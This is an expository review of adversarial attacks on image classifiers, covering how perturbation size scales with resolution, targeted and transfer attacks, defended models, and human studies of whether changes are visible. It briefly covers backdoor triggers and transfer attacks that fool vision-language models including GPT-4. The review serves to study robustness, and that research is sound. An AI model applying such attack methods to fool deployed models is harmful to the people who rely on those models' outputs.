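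In one example from Pal and colleagues, the points of one class are concentrated around a single spot on a sphere, and those of the other are spread evenly over the rest. A classifier with a flat boundary between the two classes is robust to small changes for most points. The peak density of the concentrated class is infinite, so a bound like the one above guarantees nothing here, though Pal and colleagues stress that the earlier theorem is still correct. Their own result doesn't, in general, provide a way to find the robust classifier.

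Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tried to measure how concentrated real classes are. For each class in three image collections, they found the smallest box, aligned with the main directions in which the images vary, that contained all the sample images. They then calculated

λ = −ln(volume of the box) / n

If λ stays above zero as n grows, the volume shrinks exponentially. For photographs of vegetable seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32×32 to 2.91 at 96×96, so the typical side of the box shrank from 45% of the brightness range to about 5%.

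If a class fits in such a box, U is at least exp(λn), and the theorem guarantees nothing until the average squared change per value reaches about λ/π. The lowest λ for any class in the results was 0.66, for photographs of pizza at 32×32. Even there, the typical change would have to be 46% of the brightness range, or 117 levels out of 255. Most attacks in the experiments needed less than three levels, so the theorem cannot explain why they worked.

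The exact values of λ are doubtful. The researchers needed more images than there were values per image, so they made about 30,000 per class by flipping, rotating, cropping and otherwise altering a few hundred originals, or a few thousand for some classes. A 96×96 image has 27,648 values, so there were barely more images than dimensions. Some directions show almost no variation because the sample is so small, and this could account for part of the rise in λ. The qualitative point is safer, since neighbouring pixels in photographs are very similar. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues make the same objection to explanations that assume evenly spread data.

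### The same photographs at four resolutions

With the theorem silent on photographs, the question becomes one for experiments. Comparing ImageNet with CIFAR-10 mixes resolution with content, and enlarging small pictures adds no detail. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues avoided both problems by starting with large images and shrinking them to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side. They used three collections:

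- VegSeed, with 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes;
- Food-30, with 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes;
- ResynthDB, with 17,411 AI-generated images, for which the model has to identify which of ten image generators made the picture.

They trained a separate set of networks for each resolution, using four designs. Three of these, MobileNet, EfficientNet and ResNet-50, had already been trained on ImageNet. The fourth combined a small classifier with CLIP, an image encoder that OpenAI trained on pictures and text from the web. Each design had an ordinary version and three defended versions, one with adversarial training, one that compressed the input as a JPEG, and one that used another network to remove noise. In total, there were 192 networks across the three collections.

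The attack was a version of PGD with a budget too large to matter. It stopped as soon as the network made a mistake, with the step size tuned to keep the perturbation small. For each network, the researchers reported the mean squared error (MSE) within which the attack fooled 90% of the images that the network had classified correctly. With values between 0 and 1, PSNR is −10 · log₁₀(MSE), so these errors convert directly into decibels. On Food-30, the undefended networks gave these results:

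| Undefended network | 64 pixels | 128 pixels | 256 pixels | 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 49.0 dB | 55.2 dB | 60.2 dB | 63.5 dB |
| ResNet-50 | 48.7 dB | 53.1 dB | 56.8 dB | 57.6 dB |
| EfficientNet | 49.4 dB | 53.9 dB | 59.7 dB | 60.7 dB |
| CLIP with classifier | 54.0 dB | 57.0 dB | 59.5 dB | 62.1 dB |

The change per value needed to fool each network shrank at each higher resolution. ResNet-50 required the largest changes, but even its typical change was only 0.94 brightness levels at 64 pixels and a third of a level at 400. Rounding to whole levels would erase much of a change that small, so an attacker who had to save the image would probably need a slightly larger one. Still, higher resolution alone clearly doesn't force an attacker to change the image visibly to fool these networks.

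However, the L2 distance for ResNet-50 rose from 0.41 at 64 pixels to 0.91 at 400, because the number of values grew faster than the squared change per value fell. For MobileNet, it rose only from 0.39 to 0.46, close to the constant distance that the corrected linear argument predicts.

To compare resolutions, the researchers used the network that was hardest to fool at each one, which was always a defended model. On VegSeed, the error fell from 6.67 × 10⁻⁴ at 64 pixels to 4.32 × 10⁻⁵ at 400, so the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) rose from 31.8 to 43.6 dB. The typical change per value fell from 6.6 levels to 1.7. Part of this difference comes from a change of network, since EfficientNet was the hardest to fool at 64 pixels and ResNet-50 at the other sizes. With ResNet-50 at every size, PSNR rose from 36.2 to 43.6 dB. Food-30 gives a cleaner comparison because the defended ResNet-50 was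 the hardest to fool at every size, and PSNR rose from 35.0 to 42.5 dB.

The defended networks may also have had weaker adversarial training at high resolution. Each training attack took at most 200 steps of size 0.01. If these were L2 lengths, as is usual for this kind of attack, no attack changed a training image by more than 2 in total. Spread evenly, a change of 2 is 4.6 levels per value at 64 pixels but only 0.7 at 400. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues instead set the strength of adversarial training per value, and in their experiments strong training removed the effect of size. So the 2026 results can't show that resolution makes defended models easier to fool when training is equally strong per pixel, though this problem doesn't affect the results for ordinary networks.

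The results also do not show that detailed images are inherently easier to attack. A classifier for 256-pixel images could first average them down to 64 pixels, as in the argument about enlarged digits. Averaging cannot increase the typical change per value, so this classifier should be roughly as hard to fool as the 64-pixel network. The trained networks did worse, which suggests a fault in how they use the extra pixels. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues hold this view. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the main cause is geometry, the data or the design of the networks.

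CLIP's encoder resizes every image to 224 by 224 pixels, so the network received the same number of values in each test. The attack still needed less change per value on the larger originals. For this model, the size of the image that the attacker can edit must matter in some way that the number of network inputs doesn't explain.

Shrinking an image doesn't change its subject, so these experiments don't test other kinds of complexity, such as the number of classes or the variety within them. The three collections differ in both, but also in subject and task. The task can matter a lot. On ResynthDB, the undefended ResNet-50's error fell by a factor of about 130 between 64 and 400 pixels, compared with 8 on Food-30. One plausible reason is that image generators leave faint traces in fine detail, which shrinking removes and a small perturbation can disturb.

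The experiments also measured average error rather than visibility. The average can be low even when a small area changes a lot, although gradient attacks usually spread their changes widely. This hardly matters for changes of a third of a level, but for the defended models, visibility could depend on the picture because busy content hides noise better than a plain background.

### The cost of choosing the wrong answer

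A targeted attack has to reach one particular label, so it should need a larger change. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extended Shafahi and colleagues' theorem to estimate the extra cost. If the target's region fills at least a share V of the cube, the additional L2 distance is about

√(ln(1/V) / π)

For a region that fills a thousandth of the cube, this is about 1.5 at any resolution. Spread evenly across the image, that is nearly 7 levels per value at 32×32 but about 1 at 224×224. So the relative change needed to reach a chosen label should shrink toward zero as resolution grows.

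This result also assumes that U stays bounded, which the researchers' own measurements contradict, and that every label keeps a reasonable share of the cube. They consider the second assumption realistic for accurate classifiers, but a classifier could be accurate on photographs and still assign almost all noise images to a few labels, leaving the others with tiny regions.

The experiments are more informative. At each resolution, the researchers attacked the network that was hardest to fool, targeting each label in turn. The targeted rows below average over all target labels, and the last row for each collection is for the label that needed the largest change.

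| Collection and attack | 64 pixels | 128 pixels | 256 pixels | 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed, untargeted | 31.8 dB | 40.0 dB | 41.3 dB | 43.6 dB |
| VegSeed, targeted | 25.9 dB | 34.8 dB | 38.0 dB | 40.1 dB |
| VegSeed, hardest target | 23.8 dB | 33.5 dB | 36.6 dB | 38.7 dB |
| Food-30, untargeted | 35.0 dB | 38.3 dB | 40.6 dB | 42.5 dB |
| Food-30, targeted | 29.5 dB | 33.3 dB | 36.0 dB | 38.3 dB |
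| Food-30, hardest target | 27.6 dB | 31.3 dB | 34.4 dB | 36.0 dB |
| ResynthDB, untargeted | 41.5 dB | 44.3 dB | 51.9 dB | 54.8 dB |
| ResynthDB, targeted | 36.1 dB | 40.7 dB | 47.9 dB | 48.9 dB |
| ResynthDB, hardest target | 33.4 dB | 38.9 dB | 46.2 dB | 46.7 dB |

On VegSeed, a targeted attack needed 3.8 times the squared error of an untargeted one at 64 pixels and 2.25 times at 400. On Food-30 the ratio fell from 3.6 to 2.6. These ratios compare squared errors, so the targeted attack typically changed each value by 1.5 to 2 times as much. ResynthDB fits the prediction less well, because its ratio fell from 3.5 to 2.3 at 128 pixels and then rose to 3.9 at 400. The researchers suggest that ratios between such tiny errors are sensitive to numerical noise. They also note that the absolute gap between the two attacks shrank in every collection, but this is weaker evidence, because the gap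 would shrink as both errors fell even if the ratio stayed constant.

The smallest images in the table have the largest perturbations. To give VegSeed photographs the hardest target label, the attack needed a typical change of more than 16 levels per value at 64 pixels, but only 3 at 400.

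## Experiments on defended and unseen models, where changes become visible

Attackers have to change an image more to fool an adversarially trained model. In the Food-30 tests, the typical change per value needed to fool the defended ResNet-50 was about 5 to 6.5 times as large as for the ordinary one, depending on the resolution. The changes also tend to look different. Attacks on ordinary models mostly add something like faint noise, while an attack on a defended model may make a frog start to look like a deer.

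### Weak features and strong features

Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, explain this difference with a toy model that they take from earlier work. Each input has a correct label y, which is either +1 or −1, and d + 1 features:

- x₁ equals y with probability p, for instance 90%, and −y otherwise;
- each of the other d features follows a normal distribution with mean αy and variance 1, where α is small.

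The first feature stands for something people would also use, such as the shape of an animal, and the others stand for faint patterns that people don't notice. If d is 10,000 and α is 0.03, a single weak feature has the right sign only 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. Ordinary training rewards accuracy, so it favours the average over x₁.

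An attacker can then move every weak feature by 0.06 in the wrong direction. The mean becomes −0.03y and the classifier's accuracy falls to about 0.1%, while a person looking at x₁ sees no difference. A classifier that uses only x₁ would be immune to this attack. To fool it, the attacker has to push x₁ past zero, which takes a change of more than 1, about 17 times as large. A person who relies on x₁ will then see the wrong class too. (The paper gives the size of this change as 2α, but that wouldn't flip the sign of x₁ when α is small.)

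The toy model shows how a defence could lead to meaningful changes, but it can't show that real defences do, because it assumes that people and the defended classifier rely on the same strong feature.

Addepalli and colleagues also looked at attacked CIFAR-10 images. At 8/255 the images looked unchanged to them, at 16/255 some looked partly like another class, and at 32/255 many had changed class. Low-contrast images changed at smaller perturbation sizes, which makes sense because a fixed budget is a larger share of the brightness differences that define the object. For SVHN, the house-number dataset, they put the limit of imperceptibility at 4/255 because many of its images have low contrast. These were the researchers' own impressions, not results from a viewing study.

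Fooling a defended model doesn't always require a meaningful change to the image, however. The Square attack searches at random instead of following the gradient, and Addepalli and colleagues judged that its images keep their labels. They tested it at 16/255 on a network with standard adversarial training at 8/255. The network's accuracy fell from 81.1% on clean images to 26.5%, so it misclassified about two thirds of the images it had classified correctly before the attack. A gradient attack lowered accuracy further, to 15.8%.

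Changes of meaning also cause trouble during training. If the developer trains at 16/255, the network has to learn that a frog that looks like a deer is still a frog. With standard adversarial training, doubling the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 cut accuracy on clean images from 81.1% to 64.9%. Addepalli and colleagues got around this partly by changing the attack used in training:

maximise J(θ, x′, y) − λ · LPIPS(x, x′)

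LPIPS measures how much a network's internal responses to two images differ, so penalizing it discourages changes that alter what the picture shows. The defended network kept 80.2% accuracy on clean images. LPIPS could distinguish attacks that changed the apparent class from attacks that didn't when it was computed with a defended network, but not with a standard one.

### Attacked photographs that people misread

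People who had to label CIFAR-10 images could perceive changes of 8/255, which had seemed imperceptible. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) first trained a very strong defended network on 300 million synthetic images as well as real ones. It correctly classified 93.68% of the 10,000 clean test images, and 73.71% after they were attacked at 8/255 with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. It misclassified the other 2,629 attacked images.

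Three people labelled the attacked versions of those images, marking their confidence as low or high, and then labelled the clean versions. GPT-4 labelled only the attacked versions. The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid.

In 39% of the invalid images, the picture clearly showed the wrong class, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network. The rest were ambiguous, with no clear object of the labelled class. The researchers then recalculated the scores without the invalid images:

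| | All images | Without invalid images |
|---|---|---|
| Defended network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| People, estimated | 90.46% | 96.46% |

The human figures are estimates because nobody labelled the 7,371 images that the network got right, and the researchers assumed that people would get all of those right too. People's average accuracy on the 2,629 images they did label works out at about 64%.

People would have made some of these errors without the attack. Bartoldson and colleagues report that accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked versions than on the clean ones. Depending on whether that means a relative drop or percentage points, people got 85% to 89% of the clean versions right. Their errors on clean versions therefore amount to about 3% to 4% of the whole test set, and the attack added about 6 percentage points. The way the images were selected probably explains part of the clean error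 rate, since the network had misclassified about 630 of the 2,629 images even before the attack.

The corrected score of 79.49% is also slightly too high, because the researchers looked for invalid images only among the network's failures. Any invalid image that the network labeled "correctly" stayed in the test.

There were only three raters, all of whom belonged to the research team and knew CIFAR-10. The pictures are only 32 pixels wide, so an animal's head may cover a handful of pixels, and the result may not carry over to larger photographs. The raters also named the object but did not judge whether anyone had altered the image. If a person confidently sees a bird where there used to be a deer, the image fails on label validity, but it could still pass on imperceptibility and naturalness because the person may not suspect a change.

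A separate line of evidence in the paper points to a similar limit. The researchers trained networks of many sizes on datasets of different sizes and quality, then fitted a formula to the loss under attack:

L = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E

N is the number of weights in the network and D the number of training images. As both grow, the first two terms shrink toward zero and only E remains. With perfect synthetic data, the fit gave an E of 0.48, or 89.8% accuracy by the paper's conversion from loss. That is very close to the human estimate of 90.46%, but I wouldn't read much into it, because a second version of the fit gave an E of 0.52, or about 87%, and both are long extrapolations. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching people would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with a little over 10²¹ for their best network. Still, one would expect a ceiling well below 100% if some attacked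 images no longer fit their labels.

RobustBench, the public leaderboard for defended models, still ranks this 2024 network first on CIFAR-10, at 73.71%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) also lists it first. A modified version of the network reached 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to the modification reduced that to 73.10%. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the human study.

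*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes an informal test on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Fort showed a lecture audience two images attacked within 8/255, along with a short list of classes. Most of the audience saw a road instead of a house and a mountain instead of the sea, as the model did. Fort picked the two images, so the result doesn't show how common this is.

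The same note describes an error that comparing the finished images with the originals would have revealed. Another team had reported breaking a defence that Fort co-designed, reducing its accuracy to nearly zero with changes of up to 8/255. But their code ran the attack for up to 20 rounds, and each round measured the limit from the previous round's output instead of the original image. So the change grew to about 16/255 after two rounds and 31/255 after four, and it could reach 160/255 after twenty. In one example it was 83/255, which is plainly visible. The team hadn't noticed the mistake, and they acknowledged it when Fort pointed it out.

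### Using defended models to change what people see

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used defended models to find image changes that would mislead people. They used PGD to alter 224-by-224-pixel ImageNet photographs, with either an ordinary or a defended ResNet-50 as the guide. Participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second and then chose among nine animal categories.

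When a network defended at an L2 budget of 3 guided changes to an image within an L2 budget of 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the original animal. When the attack aimed at a particular animal, 60% of answers named it, compared with about 11% expected from guessing. Changes of the same size guided by the ordinary network had almost no effect on people, and neither did mixing in part of a real photograph of the target animal within the same budget, so the size of the change alone can't explain the result. Varying the viewing time between 0.1 and 0.8 seconds made little difference.

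Gaziv and colleagues call these changes small, and they are small compared with the typical L2 distance between two ImageNet photographs, about 130. But an L2 distance of 30, spread evenly, changes each value by nearly 20 brightness levels, more than twice the usual CIFAR-10 budget, and the PSNR is only 22 dB. The share of answers naming the target had already passed 10% at an L2 distance of about 9, or 6 levels per value. As in the CIFAR-10 study, participants only named what they saw, so the experiment doesn't show whether they noticed that the photographs were altered.

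Defending a network against larger changes did not always make it a better guide to changes that disrupt people's answers. A network defended at a budget of 3 was a much better guide than one defended at 1, but changes made with a network defended at 10 disrupted people's answers less for the same budget. Even with the best guide, disrupting people's answers took about twice the change needed to disrupt those of a similar defended network. *L-WISE* (2024) later used small changes to make an image's true category easier for people to see.

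*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested how far the similarity between defended models and people goes. The researchers used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two defended ImageNet models confidently disagreed, and sixty people then chose between the two models' answers. The four models each matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, no better than chance, while the majority answer of other participants matched them about 86% of the time.

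The four models' scores have to average about 50%, because each picture sets two models against each other and a person can agree with only one of them. So the figure near 50% shows only that no model did clearly better than the rest. A fairer test used 17 other defended models that played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Defended models therefore use some of the same features as people, but an attacker can still find changes that affect a model's answer and not a person's.

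### When the label changes and the model does not

A model can also be too stable. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for small changes, like the 4 redrawn as a 9, that make people see a different class while the model keeps its original answer.

They argue that L2 distance does not always match meaning. Redrawing that 4 as a 9 is a smaller change in L2 than adding harmless noise to it. The noise may still fool a model that resists only changes smaller than the redrawing, but a model that resists changes as large as the noise will also ignore the redrawing and call the 9 a 4. No perturbation budget avoids both errors unless the distance always puts images of the same class closer together than images of different classes.

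Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance that guarantees label validity is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because anyone who had one could correctly label any new image by looking up the nearest labelled example. A simple formula for such a distance is therefore unlikely.

They tested the argument on MNIST. For each digit, a program searched for a similar digit of another class, allowing small shifts and rotations, and moved the original toward it within a limit on how much each pixel could change. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand, using software that enforced the limit. Forty people labelled the results. At a limit of 0.4 per pixel, at least 70% of them agreed on a new label for 37% of the automated examples and 88% of the hand-made ones.

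The researchers then tested a certified model, proven to keep at least 87% accuracy against any change of up to 0.4. It agreed with people on only 63% of the automated examples and 12% of the hand-made ones. The proof is still correct, but its definition of the right answer is the original label, even where people now see a different digit. On the automated examples where people saw a different digit, an undefended network agreed with them 51% of the time, compared with 8% to 27% for five defended models.

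A budget of 0.4 equals 102 brightness levels, which would ruin most photographs. The mismatch between a change's measured size and its visible effect also occurs outside digit images. In one ImageNet example from Tramèr and colleagues, an L2 change of 19 replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same L2 size was imperceptible.

In some respects, though, defended models don't ignore more of what people see than undefended models do. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) altered images without changing a network's response, and people recognised the altered images more often when the network was defended.

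### The cost of attacking an unseen model

In a transfer attack, the attacker has to guess which way each colour value should move. The linear model from the resolution experiments gives a rough idea of the cost. Suppose the attacker follows the gradient of another network and its direction is right for the target in a share q of the values. If all weights are about the same size, the values that move the wrong way cancel part of the effect, and the target's score shifts by

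ε · m · n · (2q − 1)

With full knowledge, q is 100% and nothing cancels. If q is 55%, the shift is a tenth as large, so the attacker needs ten times the budget. At 50%, the attack does nothing. These values are only examples, but they show why an attacker may need a change of several brightness levels when the target is unknown, even though less than one level was enough for ordinary networks in the resolution experiments. The attacker also can't check when to stop, so they have a reason to go well past the point where the known network fails.

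Transfer attacks on ImageNet models usually use the conventional budget of 16/255, four times the 4/255 that RobustBench uses for defended ImageNet models. A high success rate at 16/255 doesn't show whether 6/255 would have been enough. The limit also doesn't guarantee that an image's original label stays valid. Tramèr and colleagues cite a pattern within 16/255 that makes a cat look like a print on a shower curtain, and "shower curtain" is an ImageNet class.

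An attacker can improve transfer by choosing a better network to make the change with, but this may also make the change more meaningful to people. Gaziv and colleagues found that changes made with a defended network carried over better to a second network of the same kind than changes made with an ordinary network did. The changes made with the defended network were also the ones that misled people.

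Results by target class are consistent with this. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) built targeted transfer attacks using only CLIP. Against a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, the success rate was 95.3% for "bicycle" and 87.0% for "tiger" but 14.6% for "road". According to the paper, some classes depend on colours or broad shapes that a perturbation can't easily imitate. If so, successfully targeting those classes would probably take a more visible change, though success rates alone can't confirm that.

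For vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, the GPT-4 test by Bartoldson and colleagues is useful because people labelled the same images. GPT-4 got 1,469 of the 2,629 wrong, or 56%. Up to 727 of these errors may not count as successful transfers, because they could be on invalid images that people could not label reliably either. That leaves at least 742 errors on valid images, or 39% of the valid set. Even this figure may overstate the attack's effect, because GPT-4 was not tested on the clean versions and might have misread some of those tiny photographs too.

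## Studies of whether people notice norm-bounded changes

In the experiments with defended models, people named what an altered picture showed but were not asked whether it looked altered. Other researchers have asked that question, and their results differ widely even for perturbations with the same budget.

### With and without the original

*Hide and Seek*, by Liu, Li and colleagues, showed viewers images from 20 attacks, an unusually wide range. Ten of the attacks make adversarial examples and ten are backdoor attacks. In a backdoor attack, someone tampers with a network or its training data so that a chosen pattern, such as a yellow sticker on a stop sign, triggers a wrong answer. The images came from ImageNet, CIFAR-10, SVHN, a set of German traffic signs and two sets of coloured digits, MNIST-M and SYNDIGIT.

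Computer science students at three institutions returned 1,526 questionnaires with 30,369 judgements. Each questionnaire had 20 items and used one of three viewing conditions:

- Side by side: the student saw an original next to a second image and decided whether the two looked identical.
- With samples: the student saw three clean images from the same dataset, then judged 20 others.
- No reference: the student judged 20 images without any known clean ones.

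| | Side by side | With samples | No reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered images flagged | 75.9% | 62.2% | 67.9% |
| Clean images flagged | 5.2% | 12.5% | 23.7% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.3 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

Liu, Li and colleagues had expected the students without a reference to do worst. The detection rate was higher than with samples, so they rejected the idea that attacks easily escape people who don't know a dataset. But the share of clean images that students flagged nearly doubled as well. The last row of the table separates the two effects with a standard formula from signal detection theory:

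d′ = z(share of altered images flagged) − z(share of clean images flagged)

Here z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. Someone guessing at random would score 0, however often they say "altered". By this measure, students without samples were more inclined to call images altered but slightly worse at telling altered images from clean ones. The values are rough because the averages pool many attacks and datasets.

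Those averages also exaggerate how visible ordinary adversarial noise is. Some attacks had more than one setting, and only nine of the 23 settings were noise attacks that make adversarial examples. Students detected these 62.0% of the time side by side and 49.4% of the time with samples. Most of the nine had a budget of 8/255. Students detected Carlini and Wagner's attack, which keeps shrinking the perturbation, only 23.3% of the time side by side.

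The other categories behaved differently:

- Noise used as a backdoor trigger was stronger, and students noticed it 70% to 80% of the time.
- Patches, such as a small black-and-white square, had detection rates of around 90% in all three conditions.
- Changes to the whole image, such as filters and warping, fell from 72.9% side by side to about 50% in the other two conditions.

A filtered photograph is obvious next to its original but can look natural without it. Students flagged an Instagram filter 98.6% of the time when they saw the two images side by side, but only 33% to 39% of the time in the other conditions, since many real photographs have such filters. A square stuck on a traffic sign, by contrast, looks wrong even without the original. Noise was the hardest category to spot in the first two conditions, but whole-image changes were the hardest when students had no reference image,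 at 53.7%.

Patches can also be hard to notice. *IAP* (2025) describes an attack that chooses a patch's position and content to make it less visible. Twenty-eight people with a machine-learning background compared clean and attacked images side by side, with the option to answer that both looked clean or both looked attacked. They picked out the attacked image 4.2% of the time, compared with 94.5% for an ordinary patch attack.

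Liu, Li and colleagues had also planned to recruit viewers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They paid for 200 questionnaires at $0.50 each and included pairs of identical images and pairs of completely different images as checks. Workers called both kinds of pair different about half the time, which is what guessing would produce, so the researchers dropped the plan.

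### Why detailed pictures hide noise

In *Hide and Seek*, the choice of dataset had little effect on the numerical quality scores but a clear effect on what viewers noticed. When students had sample images, they found noise harder to notice on ImageNet's detailed photographs than on simpler images. On SYNDIGIT, where a digit usually stands on a clean background, they noticed most attacks of every kind. If complex datasets led to visible changes, one would expect the opposite.

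Vision scientists have a well-tested explanation for the effect of detail. In contrast masking, a busy background makes a faint pattern harder to see. Zhang, Seemiller and Geisler (2023), in *Phase-dependent asymmetry of pattern masking in natural images*, summarise earlier measurements on photographs with a short formula:

a ∝ L × C × S

The threshold a is how strong a pattern must be before people can detect it. L is the brightness of the background, C its contrast, and S the similarity between its mix of coarse and fine detail and that of the pattern. Suppose a patch of leaves has eight times the contrast of a patch of sky, with the other factors equal. If noise becomes visible at 2 brightness levels in the sky, it would take 16 levels in the leaves. Similarity would probably widen the gap, because leaves and noise both contain a lot of fine detail. (The formula can't apply to a perfectly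 flat patch, where it would make even the tiniest change visible.)

Zhang, Seemiller and Geisler tested in more depth how a pattern's similarity to its background affects whether people see it. Three people looked at patches of photographs for a quarter of a second each and reported whether a faint striped pattern was present. The pattern had to be stronger for them to detect it when its detail resembled the background's. But it was easier to see when its light and dark stripes lined up with light and dark areas in the photograph.

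The researchers also cite a finding that, with average brightness, contrast and similarity held equal, a pattern is easier to detect on a background that varies from place to place. Noise spread over a whole photograph could therefore be invisible in the trees but visible in the sky above them. *A Turing Test for artificial nets devoted to vision* (Vila-Tomás, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues, 2026) includes masking by background contrast and by similar features among ten basic properties that a realistic model of human vision should reproduce.

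Masking probably explains part of the dataset result in *Hide and Seek*, but the students also saw the datasets at different scales. The researchers shrank ImageNet pictures to 200 by 200 pixels and enlarged the small images to four times their original size. Shrinking blends neighbouring pixels, which partly cancels noise that brightens one pixel and darkens the next. Enlarging makes each noisy pixel about four screen pixels wide.

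Coarser noise is easier to see because human eyes are most sensitive to patterns with a few light-dark cycles per degree of the field of vision, and much less sensitive to very fine ones. On a desktop monitor, one degree might span 36 pixels, so noise that alternates from pixel to pixel goes through 18 cycles per degree. After a fourfold enlargement, it goes through only 4.5. In *The spatial area of the normalization pool in early visual processing* (2026), people needed more contrast to detect finer patterns, and when the background had 40% contrast instead of 15%. The first result may partly reflect the patterns' overall size, since finer patterns in such tests are often smaller too.

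Image size affects patches more simply, because a patch of fixed size covers a smaller share of a larger image. A square of 4 by 4 pixels covers 1.6% of a CIFAR-10 image but only 0.03% of a 224-by-224 photograph, so students found small patches harder to notice on ImageNet.

Some small images also look odd before anyone attacks them. Students flagged 48.8% of clean MNIST-M images, which place handwritten digits on scraps of colour photographs, when they had no reference, and 30.3% when they had samples. They flagged fewer than 5.5% of clean ImageNet photographs in every condition. A high detection rate on a dataset of strange-looking images can therefore mean that people distrust all of them. Because of the scaling and the false alarms, the comparison can't show how much of ImageNet's advantage comes from its detail.

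### Different answers at the same budget

Detection rates for 8/255 also vary across later studies of larger images. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports a survey of 330 people who judged 224-pixel-wide photographs of birds one at a time. They did poorly at spotting changes of 1/255 and 2/255, but they flagged most of the altered images at 4/255 and more than 80% at 8/255.

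The design probably made detection easier. Before starting, participants saw a clean image beside one altered at 8/255, so they knew what to look for. Each participant then judged 50 images. Ten photographs appeared five times each, once clean and four times altered at different budgets, so anyone who remembered an earlier version could compare the two.

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) found much lower detection rates for a transfer attack on vision-language models. Viewers knew to look for altered images, and half of the 50 images they saw were altered. They flagged 27.4% of the altered images at a bound of 8/255 and 42% at 16/255.

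The kind of noise may explain some of this. In a second test from the same paper, ten people each saw 40 images, ten from each of four attacks, all with a budget of 16/255. The researchers told them that half the images were altered and asked them to pick the 20 most suspicious. People chose 84% of the images from one attack but about 30% of those from each of the two least visible ones. Since all 40 images were in fact altered and everyone had to choose 20, these percentages can be used to rank the attacks but not to estimate how often people would notice any of them in normal use.

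The results for faces fell in between. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) adds noise to photographs to stop others from training an image generator to imitate the person shown. Volunteers saw the original and altered photographs together and tried to pick the altered one. They did no better than chance at a bound of 4/255 and were right 60.8% of the time at 8/255. If they guessed whenever they didn't see the noise, they saw it in about 22% of the pairs at 8/255.

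The studies used different pictures, noise, instructions and scoring, so nobody can say which difference matters most. But reporting a budget of 8/255 does not show whether the change is visible. Even at 4/255, people did no better than chance on the face pairs, while most people in the bird survey noticed the change.

### A scale for changes that people miss

Two perturbations can both go unnoticed even though one is several times stronger. The usual five-grade scale for image quality puts both in the same grade, "imperceptible", and uses the other four for visible damage. *Stealthiness Assessment of Adversarial Perturbation* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduces a rating method that distinguishes between them.

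The study used 400 clean photographs, chosen to include both rich textures, such as grass and fur, and plain areas, such as sky and walls. Twelve attacks on Inception-V3, an ImageNet network, produced 10,586 successful adversarial examples. Sixty people rated them in four groups of 15, so each person judged about 2,650 pairs. They worked in a laboratory with identical monitors and viewed every image at 512 by 512 pixels, without rescaling, from about four times the image height.

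The rating had two steps. First, the observer looked at the original and the altered image for five seconds and decided whether there was a visible difference. If there was, they gave a score between 0 and 80 according to how annoying it was. If not, they opened a grey map of the difference between the images, amplified five times, and raised the amplification until something appeared:

| What the observer saw | Score |
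|---|---|
| Change appears in the 5× map | 80 |
| Change appears in the 10× map | 85 |
| Change appears in the 15× map | 90 |
| Change appears in the 20× map | 95 |
| Nothing appears even at 20× | 100 |

The map weights red, green and blue by 0.299, 0.587 and 0.114, because people are most sensitive to green. At 20×, a one-level change in green shows as about 12 levels of grey, and the same change in blue as about 2.

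Carlini and Wagner's attack and the weakest version of FGSM, with a budget of about 1.3/255, produced most of the images with average ratings of 80 or more. One FGSM image with a budget of about 10/255 had an average rating of 33, in the "annoying" range. No image averaged 100. The researchers also trained a model to predict the ratings.

The finer scale is useful to someone trying to make a perturbation weaker, but only scores below 80 measure how visible the damage is. Scores from 80 to 100 measure how close the two images are. Someone who needs a 20× map to find a change has learned how small it is, which a computer could measure directly.

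The design has two other weaknesses. Every pair in the dataset includes an altered image, always on the right, so the ratings provide no false-alarm rate. The rule for removing outliers also seems far too strict. It discards any score outside the mean ± 1.96σ/√15, where σ is the standard deviation of the 15 scores. That formula measures the uncertainty of the mean, not the spread of individual scores. If the scores are normally distributed, the rule as printed removes about nine of the 15. The average may not change much, because the rule cuts from both ends, but it would be based on only about six people's scores.

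### Magnifying a change without the original

A difference map needs the original image, which an outside inspector usually doesn't have. Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019), in *Smooth Adversarial Examples*, asked whether someone with only one image could still bring out a hidden perturbation. Their method rescales each pixel according to its surroundings:

mag(x) = (x − μ) / (βσ + (1 − β)σ_all)

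Here μ is the average of nearby pixels, σ is their standard deviation, and σ_all is the standard deviation of the whole image. The averaging gives more weight to pixels of similar brightness, which keeps edges sharp. The researchers set β = 0.8, so the local standard deviation counts most.

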